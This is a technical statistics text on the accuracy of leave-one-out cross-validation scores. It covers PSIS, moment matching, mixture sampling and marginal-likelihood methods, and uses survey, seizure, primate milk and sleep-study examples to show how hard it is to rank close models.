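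In Vehtari and Bockting's tests, moment matching reduced the bias from 61 to 1.3 nats for one Poisson regression and from 21 to 1.0 for the other. For two other models it raised the bias, from 3.3 to 3.9 nats and from 2.2 to 3.7. It often lowered k-hat without improving the score, probably because it uses the same draws to choose the transformation and compute the new weights. Using half of the draws for each task removed this bias but added so much noise that the total error was no smaller.

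Bindoff (2026), in *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability*, modelled 236 seizure counts from epilepsy patients using a Poisson regression with a separate effect for each count. PSIS flagged 97 counts, and 37 of them were still flagged after moment matching. Compared with refits, the typical error per flagged count was 0.64 nats for PSIS, 0.66 after moment matching and 0.04 after integrating out the effects. Bindoff explains that removing a count lets its effect return to the prior, and that moment matching cannot reproduce this change because it only shifts and rescales the existing draws.

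The errors were large enough to alter a model comparison. PSIS put the Poisson model 39.3 nats ahead of a negative-binomial model, which allows for the extra variation without separate effects. Refitting for the 97 flagged counts reduced the lead to 11.0 nats, and integration reduced it to 3.1, about one standard error. Much of the difference between 11.0 and 3.1 came from counts with a k-hat just below the threshold, which PSIS also scored too high. Integration closely matched 40 individual refits, with no noticeable bias. Those refits have their own errors, but in Vehtari and Bockting's similar roach model the total bias of refitting was only −0.65 nats, far too small to explain the drop from 39.3.

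### Mixture sampling compared with PSIS

Mixture sampling had a typical error below 1 nat in 18 of 35 combinations, compared with 14 for PSIS. But its bias was 118 nats for the Poisson regression on which refitting failed worst, and its error was 337 nats for the questionnaire model.

Balancing the mixture reduced the error in 27 of the 36 combinations where Vehtari and Bockting tried both versions. In one run of a model of sleep study data, one observation made up 99.8% of the mixture before balancing. After balancing, no observation made up more than about 1.5%, and the error fell from 4.4 to 0.5 nats. The questionnaire model's error fell from 337 to 66 nats, which is still far too large for its score to be trusted.

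When the observations are about equally hard to predict, balancing only adds noise. For one such model, it reduced the share of trusted runs from 100% to 2%, but the share returned to 100% with 16,000 draws. Vehtari and Bockting recommend balancing by default because more draws fix this problem, and the number needed can be roughly estimated from the first run's error estimate.

### A score from two marginal likelihoods

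Gustafsson and Villani's study, from October 2026, avoids averaging the densities of an outlier altogether. Since p(y) = p(y_i | y_-i) p(y_-i), the log CPO is a difference between two log marginal likelihoods:

ln CPO_i = ln p(y) − ln p(y_-i).

If the flat prior's density is taken as 1, the two terms for the value 5 in Model A are −15.48 and −4.45. Their difference is −11.03, as before.

One way to compute a marginal likelihood is a method that Siddhartha Chib published in 1995. It rearranges Bayes' rule into

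p(y) = p(y | θ*) p(θ*) / p(θ* | y),

which holds at any parameter value θ*. Doing the same without observation i and dividing gives

CPO_i = p(y_i | θ*) × p(θ* | y_-i) / p(θ* | y).

The outlier enters the first factor, which is calculated exactly, without draws. The analyst needs draws only to estimate the heights of the two posteriors at θ*, and can choose a θ* where both are easy to estimate. At μ = 1, the three quantities for the value 5 are 0.000134, 0.108 and 0.892, which again give 0.0000162.

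Gustafsson and Villani tested this on a model of US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, using 243 quarters from 1959 to 2019. They scored forecasts of the last 200 quarters, each made from the quarters before it. They used the score to choose the model's overall shrinkage, a setting that controls how strongly the prior pulls the coefficients towards simple values. The usual method fitted the model 200 times for each setting. The alternative needed only two marginal likelihoods, one for all the data and one for the first 43 quarters.

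In five runs with different seeds, refitting selected settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45, while Chib's method selected 0.50 once and 0.55 four times. Much of the instability came from one quarter, 1980Q3, when the federal funds rate fell far more than the model predicted. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated log score for that quarter could differ by 4 or 5 nats between runs.

In a second example, which has an exact answer, Gustafsson and Villani predicted the finishing times of 35 Scottish hill races from their distance and climb, comparing two versions of a regression that differed only in the prior. PSIS flagged between two and three races per run on average, and the worst outlier was Knock Hill. Scoring the flagged races by refitting the model gave results that overlapped so much across 400 runs that the random seed could determine which version scored higher. Scoring them with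 differences of marginal likelihoods instead separated the two versions clearly.

Their method is noisier than refitting for a single observation that is not an outlier. It subtracts two estimates with independent errors, while refitting has only one source of error, which is small when the observation is easy to predict. For the value 1 in Model A, 4,000 leave-one-out draws give a standard error of 0.002 nats.

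Over a long series of forecasts, refitting becomes less accurate than taking the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, because refitting adds an error for every outcome and the difference contains only two. In a version of the US model with heavier tails, where no quarter caused serious problems, the standard deviation between runs of the total score over 200 quarters was 0.54 nats for refitting and 0.14 for Chib's method.

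This benefit does not extend to a full leave-one-out score, because every log CPO contains ln p(y). An error of 0.05 nats in that one estimate adds up to 5 nats in the total for 100 observations. For cross-validation, the method is therefore better suited to a few flagged observations than to all of them.

It also requires accurate marginal likelihoods. Chib's method needs a particular kind of sampler. Bridge sampling is more general, and compares the posterior with a distribution of known total probability, usually a normal distribution fitted to the draws. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, derive a standard error for the estimated log marginal likelihood and find it reliable below 0.3. The estimated standard error cannot exceed about 1.05 however badly the method fails, so a value close to 1 is a warning that the true error may be much larger. In one case the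 reported standard error was about 1.0, while the estimates from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4.8.

The CV bridge estimates the ratio p(y)/p(y_-i) directly, which cancels much of the error in the two marginal likelihoods. Vehtari and Bockting use separate marginal likelihoods only when the posteriors do not overlap. Neither study compares the CV bridge with Chib's method.

### The order in which to try the methods

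Vehtari and Bockting recommend starting with the cheapest method and moving on only if its error estimate or its checks reject the score:

1. Fit the model to all the data and compute PSIS. Stop if every k-hat is at most 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat.
2. If fewer than 8% of the observations have a higher k-hat, try moment matching as a check. If it brings all of them down to 0.7 or less and the predicted error is below 1 nat, keep the original PSIS score.
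3. Run balanced mixture sampling, and check that its chains have converged.
4. If the model has group parameters, integrate them out and repeat PSIS or mixture sampling. This can come before step 3 when a good integration rule is available.
5. Refit the model without each part of the data, and compute the CV bridge from the new draws and the original ones.

The check in step 2 correctly rescued runs in 9 of 24 combinations, but it also accepted some bad runs. For the sleep-study model, 26 of the 35 runs it accepted had errors above 1 nat. The largest error among wrongly accepted runs was 2.6 nats, so an analyst comparing two models with close scores may prefer to skip this step.

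### Whether a badly fitting model needs an accurate score

Some statisticians would argue that a score this hard to compute is a sign of a bad model, and that the analyst should replace the model instead of improving the computation. The roach data support this view. Refitting, PSIS and mixture sampling all failed for a Poisson regression, but every method came within about 1 nat of the reference for a negative-binomial regression, which allows the counts to vary more. Vehtari and Bockting conclude that there is little reason to compute the Poisson model's score accurately if predictive checks already point to a better model.

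The forum post *A quick note what I infer from p_loo and Pareto k values* describes how to recognise such cases by comparing the effective number of parameters with the actual number. If some k-hat values are high and the effective number is far below the actual one, the model is probably misspecified. If the effective number is above the actual one, the model is probably badly misspecified. Model A has one parameter and an effective number of 4.69, so it is probably badly misspecified.

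However, a score can be hard to compute even when the model fits well. Bindoff's Poisson model with an effect for each count predicted the seizures about as well as the negative-binomial model, although PSIS failed on 97 counts for the Poisson model and none for the negative-binomial. The failures came from how the Poisson model was written, since averaging over the effects made the score easy to compute without changing the predictions. Another forum discussion, *Posterior Predictives look good, but PSIS-LOO and WAIC are bad*, also warns against confusing misspecification, predictive performance and high k-hat values.

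Gustafsson and Villani add that showing that one model is better than another requires a score for both. Giving the US model heavier-tailed errors made the score for 1980Q3 stable, but measuring the improvement still required a reliable score for the original model. They also used the score to choose a setting within a single model, when they were not considering whether to replace it.

The accuracy needed in the poor model's score depends on the size of the gap, and the direction of the bias can help settle the ranking. In Vehtari and Bockting's tests, every substantial bias was upwards for PSIS and downwards for refitting. If a model ranks behind a reliably scored competitor even by PSIS, correcting the bias would probably put it further behind, so the ranking needs no more computation. A lead by PSIS with high k-hat values does not show that the model is better, as the lead of 39.3 nats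 for the seizure counts illustrates. With refitting, a lead is believable despite the bias, but a deficit may come from the computation.

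## How much a held-out outcome can tell about two forecasts

The simplest case is to compare two fixed forecasts on independent new outcomes. Because the same data are not used to both train and test a model, the only source of error is sampling uncertainty. When the forecasts are close, it can still take thousands of outcomes to tell them apart.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose one forecast, p, is the true distribution and the other, q, is close to it. On an outcome y, p leads by

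d = ln p(y) − ln q(y).

The mean of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, here called δ. To find the variance, write q(y) = p(y)(1 + e), where e is the relative error of q at y. Both distributions add up to 1, so e averages zero when the outcomes come from p. For small e,

d = −ln(1 + e) ≈ −e + e²/2.

The −e term averages zero, so δ is about half the average of e². But −e accounts for nearly all the variation in d, so the variance of d is about the average of e², which is about 2δ.

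Over n independent outcomes, the total lead has mean nδ and standard deviation √(2nδ). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

nδ / √(2nδ) = √(nδ/2).

This ratio is 2 when nδ is 8. A gap of two standard errors therefore takes about 8/δ outcomes, at which point the expected total lead is about 8 nats and its standard deviation is 4. Since δ grows with the square of the relative error, detecting a rival forecast that is half as far from the truth takes four times as many outcomes.

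Even then, the observed lead will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. The expected lead has to be about 16 nats for the observed lead to have an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors.

### Three sample sizes

If the true chance of an event is 55%, a forecast of 55% leads a forecast of 50% by an average of

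δ = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50) = 0.0524 − 0.0474 = 0.0050 nats.

The table compares this case with two others. The last column uses the exact variance of d instead of 2δ.

| True forecast | Rival forecast | δ | Variance of d | Outcomes by 8/δ | Outcomes by exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.00501 | 0.00997 | 1,597 | 1,589 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.00312 | 0.00490 | 2,565 | 2,013 |
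| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | Normal, mean 0.2, s.d. 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 400 | 400 |

The approximation is exact for the two normal forecasts, where d = 0.02 − 0.2y. It is less accurate when comparing forecasts of 1% and 2%, because the 2% forecast has a relative error of 100% when the event occurs.

Only about 20 of the 2,013 outcomes in that case would be events. The 1% forecast gains 0.010 nats relative to the 2% forecast when the event does not occur and loses 0.693 nats when it does, so each event cancels the gain from about 68 non-events. If the true chance were 2%, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 2,530 outcomes, about 51 of them events.

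When both forecasts give the same probability every time, their ranking depends only on the share of outcomes in which the event occurs. A forecast of 55% beats one of 50% if that share is above about 52.5%, the midpoint between them. If the true share is 55%, it is 2.5 percentage points above this threshold, and 1,589 outcomes are needed for that gap to equal two standard errors.

A significance test needs only a quarter as many outcomes as the score comparison. After 400 outcomes, a true chance of 55% produces 220 events on average, which is two standard deviations above the 200 expected from a chance of 50%. The score comparison is less decisive because it separates the forecasts at a lead of zero. After 400 outcomes, the 55% forecast leads by 2 nats on average if it is true and trails by 2 nats on average if the 50% forecast is true. The standard deviation is 2 nats in both cases, so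 the two averages are two standard deviations apart but each is only one from zero. The test has this advantage only if one of the two probabilities is right, while the score comparison is still meaningful when both are wrong.

### Leads that come from luck

If the true probability of a yes is 55%, a forecast of 50% has a higher total log score than a forecast of 55% after 50 yes/no questions when at most 26 answers are yes, which has a probability of 39%. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 2% leads a forecast of 1% after 50 outcomes when the event happens at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. For the two normal forecasts, the worse one leads after 50 outcomes 24% of the time.

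Large errors show up much sooner. Ben's forecast of a 90% chance of rain, when the true chance was 70%, scored an average of 0.154 nats per day worse than Ann's correct one. If both repeated their forecasts for 50 such days, Ben would have the higher total score 4% of the time.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports similar results for a forecasting tournament scored with the Brier score. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is 10% off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%, because quadrupling the number of questions doubles the signal-to-noise ratio from about 1 to about 2.

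The best forecaster is even less certain to win when there are many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) points out that a more accurate forecaster will probably beat any one less accurate rival, but the overall winner is less likely than one might expect to be among the few best.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, each with a true chance of 50%. One contestant always answers 50%, and 20 others answer either 40% or 60% at random. By the log score, the first contestant has an 86% chance of beating any particular rival. The rivals' errors are independent, so the chance of beating all 20 is 0.864^20, or about 5%.

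### Wang and Gelman's survey models

The statisticians Wei Wang and Andrew Gelman, working with political surveys, hoped to plot cross-validated prediction error against the number of parameters and see it fall as they improved their models. They repeatedly added predictors they were sure improved the model, but the error hardly changed. They describe this problem in *Difficulty of selecting among multilevel models using predictive accuracy* (2015), and Gelman gave an informal account in an October 2015 blog post, *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance to choose among models*.

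The study used 71 yes/no questions from the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, a large public survey of Americans. For each question, Wang and Gelman predicted people's answers from their income and state of residence, using three versions of a logistic regression. No pooling estimates each group only from its own respondents. Complete pooling makes every group follow a common pattern. Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate towards the common pattern, most strongly when the group has few respondents.

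Partial pooling had the best average cross-validated log score, as Wang and Gelman expected. No pooling did very badly, because its predictions were erratic in small states with few respondents. Partial pooling beat complete pooling, which Gelman calls "crappy", by a surprisingly small margin.

They explained the result with a single group in which the true share of people who would answer yes is 40%. With the sign set so that higher is better, the expected log scores per respondent are:

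| Estimated share | Expected log score | Loss compared with the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | −0.6730 | 0 |
| 41% | −0.6732 | 0.0002 |
| 38% | −0.6739 | 0.0008 |
| 44% | −0.6763 | 0.0033 |

(The published version swaps the scores for 38% and 44%.) Improving the estimate from 44% to 41% gains only 0.0031 nats per respondent, and moving from there to the true value gains another 0.0002. Yet differences of a few percentage points matter in politics. In the 2012 presidential election, Mitt Romney received 38%, 41% and 44% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon, respectively.

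The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) calculates that detecting the gap of 0.0031 nats would take about 13,000 respondents in that one group. That figure is too high for a direct comparison because it uses the spread of one model's scores. Both models are scored on the same answers, so most of that spread cancels in the difference between their scores. The variance of the difference is 0.0036 per respondent, compared with 0.0318 for a single model's score, so the number needed falls to about 1,540. That is still far more than most surveys have in one income group of one state. Separating 41% from 38% would take about 37,000 respondents, because the midpoint of those two estimates is only half a percentage point from the truth.

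Small groups therefore have little effect on a model's score. If a group has 20 respondents, improving its estimate from 44% to 41% raises the total score by an average of 0.06 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.27. If a better model made this improvement for a tenth of all respondents and left the other predictions unchanged, the survey would need about 15,400 respondents for the model's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

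A tiny average gain can add up to clear evidence in a large survey. If the same improvement applied to 10,000 respondents, the expected lead would be 31 nats, with a standard deviation of 6. Yet a graph of average scores per respondent would barely show the difference of 0.003. Concluding that two models are tied therefore requires comparing the average gain with its standard error.

### Whether the log score is to blame

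Gelman concluded that predictive scores can be too noisy or biased even to rank models correctly. Wang (2016), in *On Model-Selection and Applications of Multilevel Models in Survey and Causal Inference*, likewise concluded that criteria such as cross-validation do not perform very well for political surveys.

Some readers of the 2015 post blamed the log score instead. One argued that the example counts against that measure, not against judging models by their predictions. In the comments on a later post, *evaluating models with predictive accuracy* (Gelman, 2016), another reader called log loss "really flat" over most of its range and described the difference between predictions of 0.1 and 0.15 as negligible. But if the true probability is 0.1, about 650 outcomes are enough for the expected difference between the two predictions' log scores to reach two standard errors.

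Changing the score would not provide more information from the same answers. The difference between two total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave the observed data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one of two fixed forecasts is true, no test based on the same data is better at telling them apart than a test based on this ratio, at a given rate of false alarms. The difficulty in Wang and Gelman's example arises because each yes/no answer gives little information about a share near 40%.

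Scores other than the log score can discard the information a held-out outcome gives about two forecasts. Gelman's 2016 post gives the example of raising the estimated probability of a rare disease from one in a million to one in a thousand. The best guess for each patient is still "healthy", so the percentage of correct guesses does not change. If one in a thousand is the true rate, the log score improves by about 0.006 nats per patient.

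### Judging the aggregate

A commenter asked Gelman what should replace predictive performance. He had no general answer, but said that in this example it makes sense to compare predictions for states instead of individual voters. Pollsters want to know a state's vote share, and they predict individual votes only as a step towards it.

An election result gives much more information about a state's share than one respondent does. Suppose two forecasts of the share are normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and means of 41% and 44%. If the result is 40%, the forecast centred on 41% scores 1.9 nats higher. On average, it would take about 600 individual answers to produce the same difference. However, an election gives only one result per state, and many survey questions never get an official result.

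In *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression…*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tested whether scores for individuals identify the best models for aggregates. They studied multilevel regression and poststratification, which fits a model to a survey, predicts the answer for each combination of characteristics such as age and state, and weights each prediction by the number of people with that combination.

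Kuh and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew a sample of 1,000 from each. Four variables could affect a person's answer and chance of being sampled. One strongly affected both, one strongly affected only the answer, one strongly affected only the chance of being sampled, and one had little effect on either. They fitted 15 models with different combinations of these variables and compared each model's leave-one-out score, estimated by PSIS, with an interval score based on the known truth.

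For predictions of individuals in the sample, the two scores had a correlation of −0.98, which is close to perfect agreement because a lower interval score is better. For estimates of the population average, it was only −0.53. Weighting the sample to match the population strengthened it to −0.69. The leave-one-out score identified the best and worst models. But it ranked models with the variable that affected only the answer slightly above models with the variable that affected both, although the latter estimated the population average almost as well as the full model. The best model also differed between subgroups, so no single ranking could suit every use of the survey.

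*Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) gives an example in which the model that predicts individuals better estimates their mean worse. Two people both have a true value of 0. One model predicts 0 and 1 for them, and the other predicts −2 and 2. The first model has the smaller average squared error for individuals, 0.5 against 4, but it estimates the mean as 0.5. The second model's errors cancel, so it gives the correct mean of 0.

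Their solution is to sum the population-weighted errors before squaring, so that opposite errors can cancel. They apply the same idea to the CRPS. Both scores require the true share in each group, which is usually unknown. The blog post *survey statistics individualism doesnt work even when weighted* (2026) notes that replacing the truth with the survey's own averages favours a model that just reproduces them. Kennedy and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out one group at a time and comparing its observed share with a prediction from the others. In their simulations, these scores ranked the models correctly but considerably understated the size of the errors. They caution that the simulated setting was severe and may not represent real surveys.

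An aggregate score should still reflect the whole forecast distribution. A commenter on Gelman's 2016 post imagined a candidate whose true vote share is 40%. One model estimates 42%, give or take 0.0001 percentage points, and another estimates 44%, give or take 5 points. The first estimate is closer but far too confident, and anyone relying on it could wrongly treat a close race as settled. If the forecasts are normal, the log score of the final share strongly favours the second model, but scoring voters one at a time favours the first. This is because each vote's predictive probability depends only on the mean of the estimated share.

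### Three readings of a near-tie

Two forecasts can have nearly equal scores because they are equally good, because there are too few outcomes, or because the outcomes cannot show the difference between them.

Two different forecasts can be equally good. When the true share is 40%, estimates of 38% and 42% have almost the same expected log score, because their errors are nearly equal and opposite. Adding respondents would not put one forecast consistently ahead. After 1,000 answers, the difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of about 2.6 nats, so either could be noticeably ahead by chance. A claim that two forecasts are equally good requires the uncertainty around their average difference in score to be small enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

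If there are too few outcomes, a near-tie between two forecasts does not rule out a difference in their quality. Suppose one forecast leads by 1 nat after 1,600 outcomes, with a standard error of 4 nats. A range of two standard errors either side runs from −7 to 9 nats, or from about −0.0044 to 0.0056 nats per outcome. This range includes 0.005 nats, the expected lead per outcome of a true forecast of 55% over one of 50%, so a difference of that size is still possible. Analysts can anticipate this problem because they know both forecasts before any outcomes arrive. If the forecasts are 55% and 50%, and one of them is true, the true forecast's expected lead after 50 outcomes is only 0.25 nats.

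Two forecasts can nearly tie like this even when the data contain evidence of an effect. The *Beta blocker cross-validation demo* (2018) uses data from a medical trial in which 39 of 674 heart patients died in the control group and 22 of 680 died in the group given beta blockers. If these death rates, 5.8% and 3.2%, were the true ones, forecasting with them instead of the overall rate of 4.5% would gain only 0.0019 nats per patient. The expected gain would reach two standard errors only after about 4,100 new patients, yet the death rates in the original 1,354 patients already differ by about 2.3 standard errors. The demo concludes that cross-validation is unnecessary here, because the model is simple enough to trust and using it directly gives a more accurate answer.

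More data of the same kind cannot help distinguish two forecasts when the outcomes do not reflect the difference between them. Suppose two models both estimate a candidate's vote share at 42%, but one is uncertain by 1 percentage point and the other by 5. If neither is updated as votes come in, both give each vote a 42% probability of going to the candidate, so their scores stay tied even after a million votes are scored one at a time. Scoring the models' forecasts of the final share would distinguish them.

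The outcomes may also come from too narrow a range of conditions. A commenter on Gelman's 2015 post described a model that predicts microwave cooking times for ten packaged foods of nearly equal thickness. Adding thickness might not improve the model's score on those foods, and could lower it by chance. But the model with thickness could do far better on a pot roast eight times as thick. Testing a few thick foods could reveal this advantage, but testing more foods of the original thickness would not.

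## Ranking models by leave-one-out scores in small samples

Comparing fitted models by leave-one-out scores is less certain than comparing fixed forecasts on new outcomes, because every observation is used both to fit the models and to score them. The usual standard error does not account for this overlap and can be much too small when two models are similar or there are few observations.

### The paired difference and its standard error

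For Models A and B, the paired difference for observation i is

d_i = ln CPO_i under A − ln CPO_i under B.

The sum of these differences is A's lead, and its usual standard error is

SE = √[n/(n − 1) × Σ (d_i − d̄)²],

where d̄ is the average difference. This equals √n times the standard deviation of the d_i.

For the values −1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, Model B's lead of 0.81 nats has a standard error of 3.75. If the error were normal, the probability that Model A predicts worse than Model B would be 0.59. The value 5 accounts for 2.39 of the 2.78 nats in Model A's favour.

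Much of the spread in the two models' scores cancels in the paired difference, as Stan's *loo glossary* points out. The models' separate standard errors are 9.3 and 12.3 nats. Combining them as if they were independent would give 15.4 nats, about four times the standard error of the paired difference.

With the 5 included, the standard error of 3.75 nats is a reason not to trust the ranking. Without the 5, the values are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the ranking looks reliable because Model B leads by 0.91 nats with a standard error of only 0.19, a lead of almost five standard errors. But if the true distribution is standard normal, B's expected lead on four new values is only 0.05 nats. The estimate is then wrong by 0.86 nats, or about 4.5 standard errors, even though neither score has any Monte Carlo error.

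### Why the standard error misleads

The formula treats the paired differences as independent, but any two of them come from fits that share most of their data. Let σ² be the variance of one difference over possible data sets, and γ the covariance between two of them. The variance of the total is then

nσ² + n(n − 1)γ.

The squared standard error has expected value n(σ² − γ), so it omits the n²γ term in the variance. One data set is not enough to determine that term, because the expected product of two differences is γ plus the square of their mean, and the mean is unknown. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. An unbiased estimator can still exist for a particular model, and Aki Vehtari reported one in a 2020 blog post for a normal model with fixed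 variance.

Knowing that variance would not be enough, because the quantity being estimated also changes with the sample. The analyst wants to know how much better A, as fitted to these data, will predict new data. Sivula and colleagues found that this quantity and its leave-one-out estimate can move in opposite directions from one sample to another, and comparing Models A and B shows why.

### Two nested models with no true difference

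Suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution, so that Model B is exactly right and Model A estimates a mean it does not need. Let Z be the sample mean divided by its standard error, or √n × ȳ. B's leave-one-out lead is

(n/2) ln[n/(n − 1)] + ½ Σ (y_i − ȳ)²/(n − 1) − Z²/2.

As n grows, the first two terms each approach ½, so B's estimated lead approaches 1 − Z²/2. The estimate's standard error approaches |Z|. B's true lead on n new observations approaches Z²/2, because A centres its predictions on the sample mean instead of 0.

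| Z | Estimated lead of B | Standard error | True lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −3.50 | 3 | 4.50 |

Because A can follow the sample, a sample mean far from 0 makes A look better but makes its predictions of new data worse. The four values left after deleting the 5 have a mean of exactly 0, so B's lead was close to 1 nat and the standard error of that lead was close to 0.

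The error of the estimate is 1 − Z². Its skewness is −2√2, or about −2.83, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution, and more data do not reduce it. Sivula and colleagues proved the same limit for comparing a regression without a covariate to one that includes a covariate whose true effect is zero.

The standard error is also too small. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.41 nats, but the standard error is below 0.67 in half of all samples. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate excludes the true difference in 34% of samples instead of about 5%. In most of these samples, Z is close to 0 and the error is at most 1 nat, so the mistake has little consequence.

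Sivula and colleagues show that if the covariate has any true effect, the skewness disappears as the sample size increases, and the larger model's expected lead grows without limit relative to its standard deviation. If the effect is tiny, this can require a very large sample.

### Shao's inconsistency result

The table also shows that the model with the unnecessary parameter gets the better leave-one-out score whenever Z is above √2 or below −√2. This happens in 15.7% of samples, whatever the sample size. The remaining 84.3% matches the limit of 0.843 that Clayton and colleagues found in 1982 for the product of CPOs.

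Jun Shao proved a general version in 1993 for linear models scored by squared error. When several candidates contain the true model, the probability that leave-one-out cross-validation selects the true model does not approach 1 as the sample grows. Yang (2008) notes that in linear regression the method is asymptotically equivalent to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each parameter by a fixed amount and has the same flaw.

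Shao's remedy is also to leave out more of the data, with the share left out approaching 100% as the sample grows. An analyst with 1,000 observations might fit the models to 100 of them, and one with 100,000 might fit them to 1,000. This makes the comparison more likely to find the true model, but the scores are then for models fitted to far fewer observations than the analyst has.

Vehtari considers the inconsistency "not that worrying". As the data accumulate, the posterior for the unnecessary coefficient concentrates on zero and the two models' predictions become indistinguishable. This resolves the concern if the goal is prediction, but ranking the models by leave-one-out scores still gives the wrong answer about one time in six if the goal is to find out whether the coefficient is zero.

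### Simulations with known answers

Sivula and colleagues tested the standard error by simulating 2,000 data sets in each of many settings, with 16 to 1,024 observations per data set. They compared a regression with an intercept and one covariate to a larger one that added a second covariate, whose true effect they varied. For each fitted pair, they measured the true difference on 4,000 further data sets of the same size and checked how often it fell where the normal approximation predicted.

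The approximation worked well when the second covariate had a clear effect and the sample was large. It failed in three situations.

When the models made similar predictions, the estimated and true differences had a strong negative correlation, and the standard error was usually too small. The skewness persisted at the largest sample sizes, as expected from the theory. Vehtari concludes that leave-one-out scores are poor at distinguishing very small effects from zero, but that the models predict about equally well when the effects are that small.

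Outliers that neither model could explain biased the estimated difference. Sivula and colleagues shifted the mean of one observation by 20 standard deviations, and the resulting bias exaggerated the difference, shrank it or reversed its sign, depending on the setting. Their theory shows that in some designs the bias grows with the square of the outlier's size. The skewness of the error shrinks at the same time, so a more symmetric error does not mean a better estimate. With 512 observations and no true effect, the outlier improved the calibration, but only because of its particular size. Analysts need predictive checks to find such misfit, because it does not show up in the standard error.

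With few observations, the standard error was again generally too small, even for well-specified models, though in individual samples it could be too large. In one small data set, an inflated standard error made a real and correctly estimated difference look doubtful. In another, the uncertainty was too low and the models looked equally good. Sivula and colleagues suggest caution below about 100 observations. Vehtari adds that calibration improves gradually, not abruptly at 100.

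They also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which imitates new samples by giving the observed differences random weights and can reproduce the skewness of those differences. It brought no practical benefit because that skewness has little connection with the skewness of the error.

Six further experiments, with 1,000 data sets each, had broadly similar results. They included a Poisson regression, a smooth curve, a model with four groups and ten-fold cross-validation. The grouped model was a partial exception, since its estimated and true differences were positively correlated. This happened because the groups truly differed more in some simulated data sets than in others.

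These experiments all compare nested regressions, in which one model contains the other. Sivula and colleagues expect similar behaviour in other model comparisons. Their calculations suggest that the skewness is usually milder for regressions with different covariates and shrinks as the sample grows.

### Primate milk

In the case study *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (2025, updated May 2026), Vehtari and Bockting apply these findings to real data. They use their smallest data set, which covers 17 primate species, to examine whether primates with larger brains produce milk with more energy per gram. The possible predictors are the logarithm of the female's body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex, its outer layer.

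Vehtari and Bockting compared four regressions. The column for the doubled standard error follows a rule of thumb for small samples.

| Predictors | Nats behind the best model | Standard error | Probability of being worse | With the standard error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex and body mass | 0 | | | |
| Body mass | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| None | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

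Taken at face value, the probabilities of 0.95 to 1.00 clearly favour the model with both predictors. With the standard errors doubled, that model is still favoured, but a reversal is quite possible. Doubling the standard errors does not correct for skewness, so the second set of probabilities is only a sensitivity check.

The coefficients look much less doubtful. In the largest model, the 95% posterior intervals exclude zero for both neocortex (1.1 to 3.7) and log body mass (−0.12 to −0.04). The two predictors are correlated and have opposite effects, so leaving one out hides the effect of the other. This explains why neither single-predictor model clearly beats the model with no predictors.

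Comparing scores is again less sensitive than testing the effect directly. The large-sample formulas for Models A and B hold for any true mean, so if the estimated mean is Z standard errors from zero, A leads by Z²/2 − 1 nats, with a standard error of |Z|. At Z = 3, most analysts would call the effect clear, but A leads by only 3.5 nats, with a standard error of 3. Z has to reach about 4.4 before the lead is twice its standard error.

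Reading the coefficients directly works best in simple models. If two predictors are strongly correlated, the interval for each coefficient can include zero even though the data rule out both being zero. Vehtari and Bockting recommend comparing predictions in that case.

They conclude that the four milk models have no practical or statistical difference in predictive performance. The statistical claim is reasonable, but the practical one is harder to accept, because a lead of 3.1 nats over 17 species is 0.18 nats per species, which is larger than the gap between Ann's and Ben's rain forecasts. The total is small mainly because there are few species. The same average lead over 170 species would total 31 nats. Their recommendation to collect more data fits the evidence better.

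### Reaction times after restricted sleep

The second data set has more observations but also outliers. It records the reaction times of 18 people whose sleep was restricted to three hours a night for a week. One model fits the same straight line over the days for everyone. Another allows each person a different starting level, and the largest model also allows each person a different slope.

Vehtari and Bockting first assumed normal errors. One observation in the middle model and three in the largest had a high Pareto k-hat. Refitting each model without its high k-hat observations, one at a time, changed the differences between the models' scores by only 1 or 2 nats. The largest model's leave-one-out log score was 14 nats higher than the middle model's, with a standard error of 9.7.

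Better computation could not fix the problems with the model itself. LOO-PIT checks showed that the largest model's predictions were too wide for most observations and too narrow for a few extreme ones. These outliers had inflated the estimated noise variance, which widened all the predictions. The largest model predicted nearly every observation better than the middle one, but a few very large differences dominated the standard error.

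They then replaced the normal errors with heavier-tailed Student t errors.

| Model | Nats behind the best, normal errors | Standard error | Nats behind the best, t errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own level and slope | 0 | | 0 | |
| Own level | 14 | 9.7 | 45 | 8.6 |
| Same line for all | 78 | 21 | 119 | 16 |

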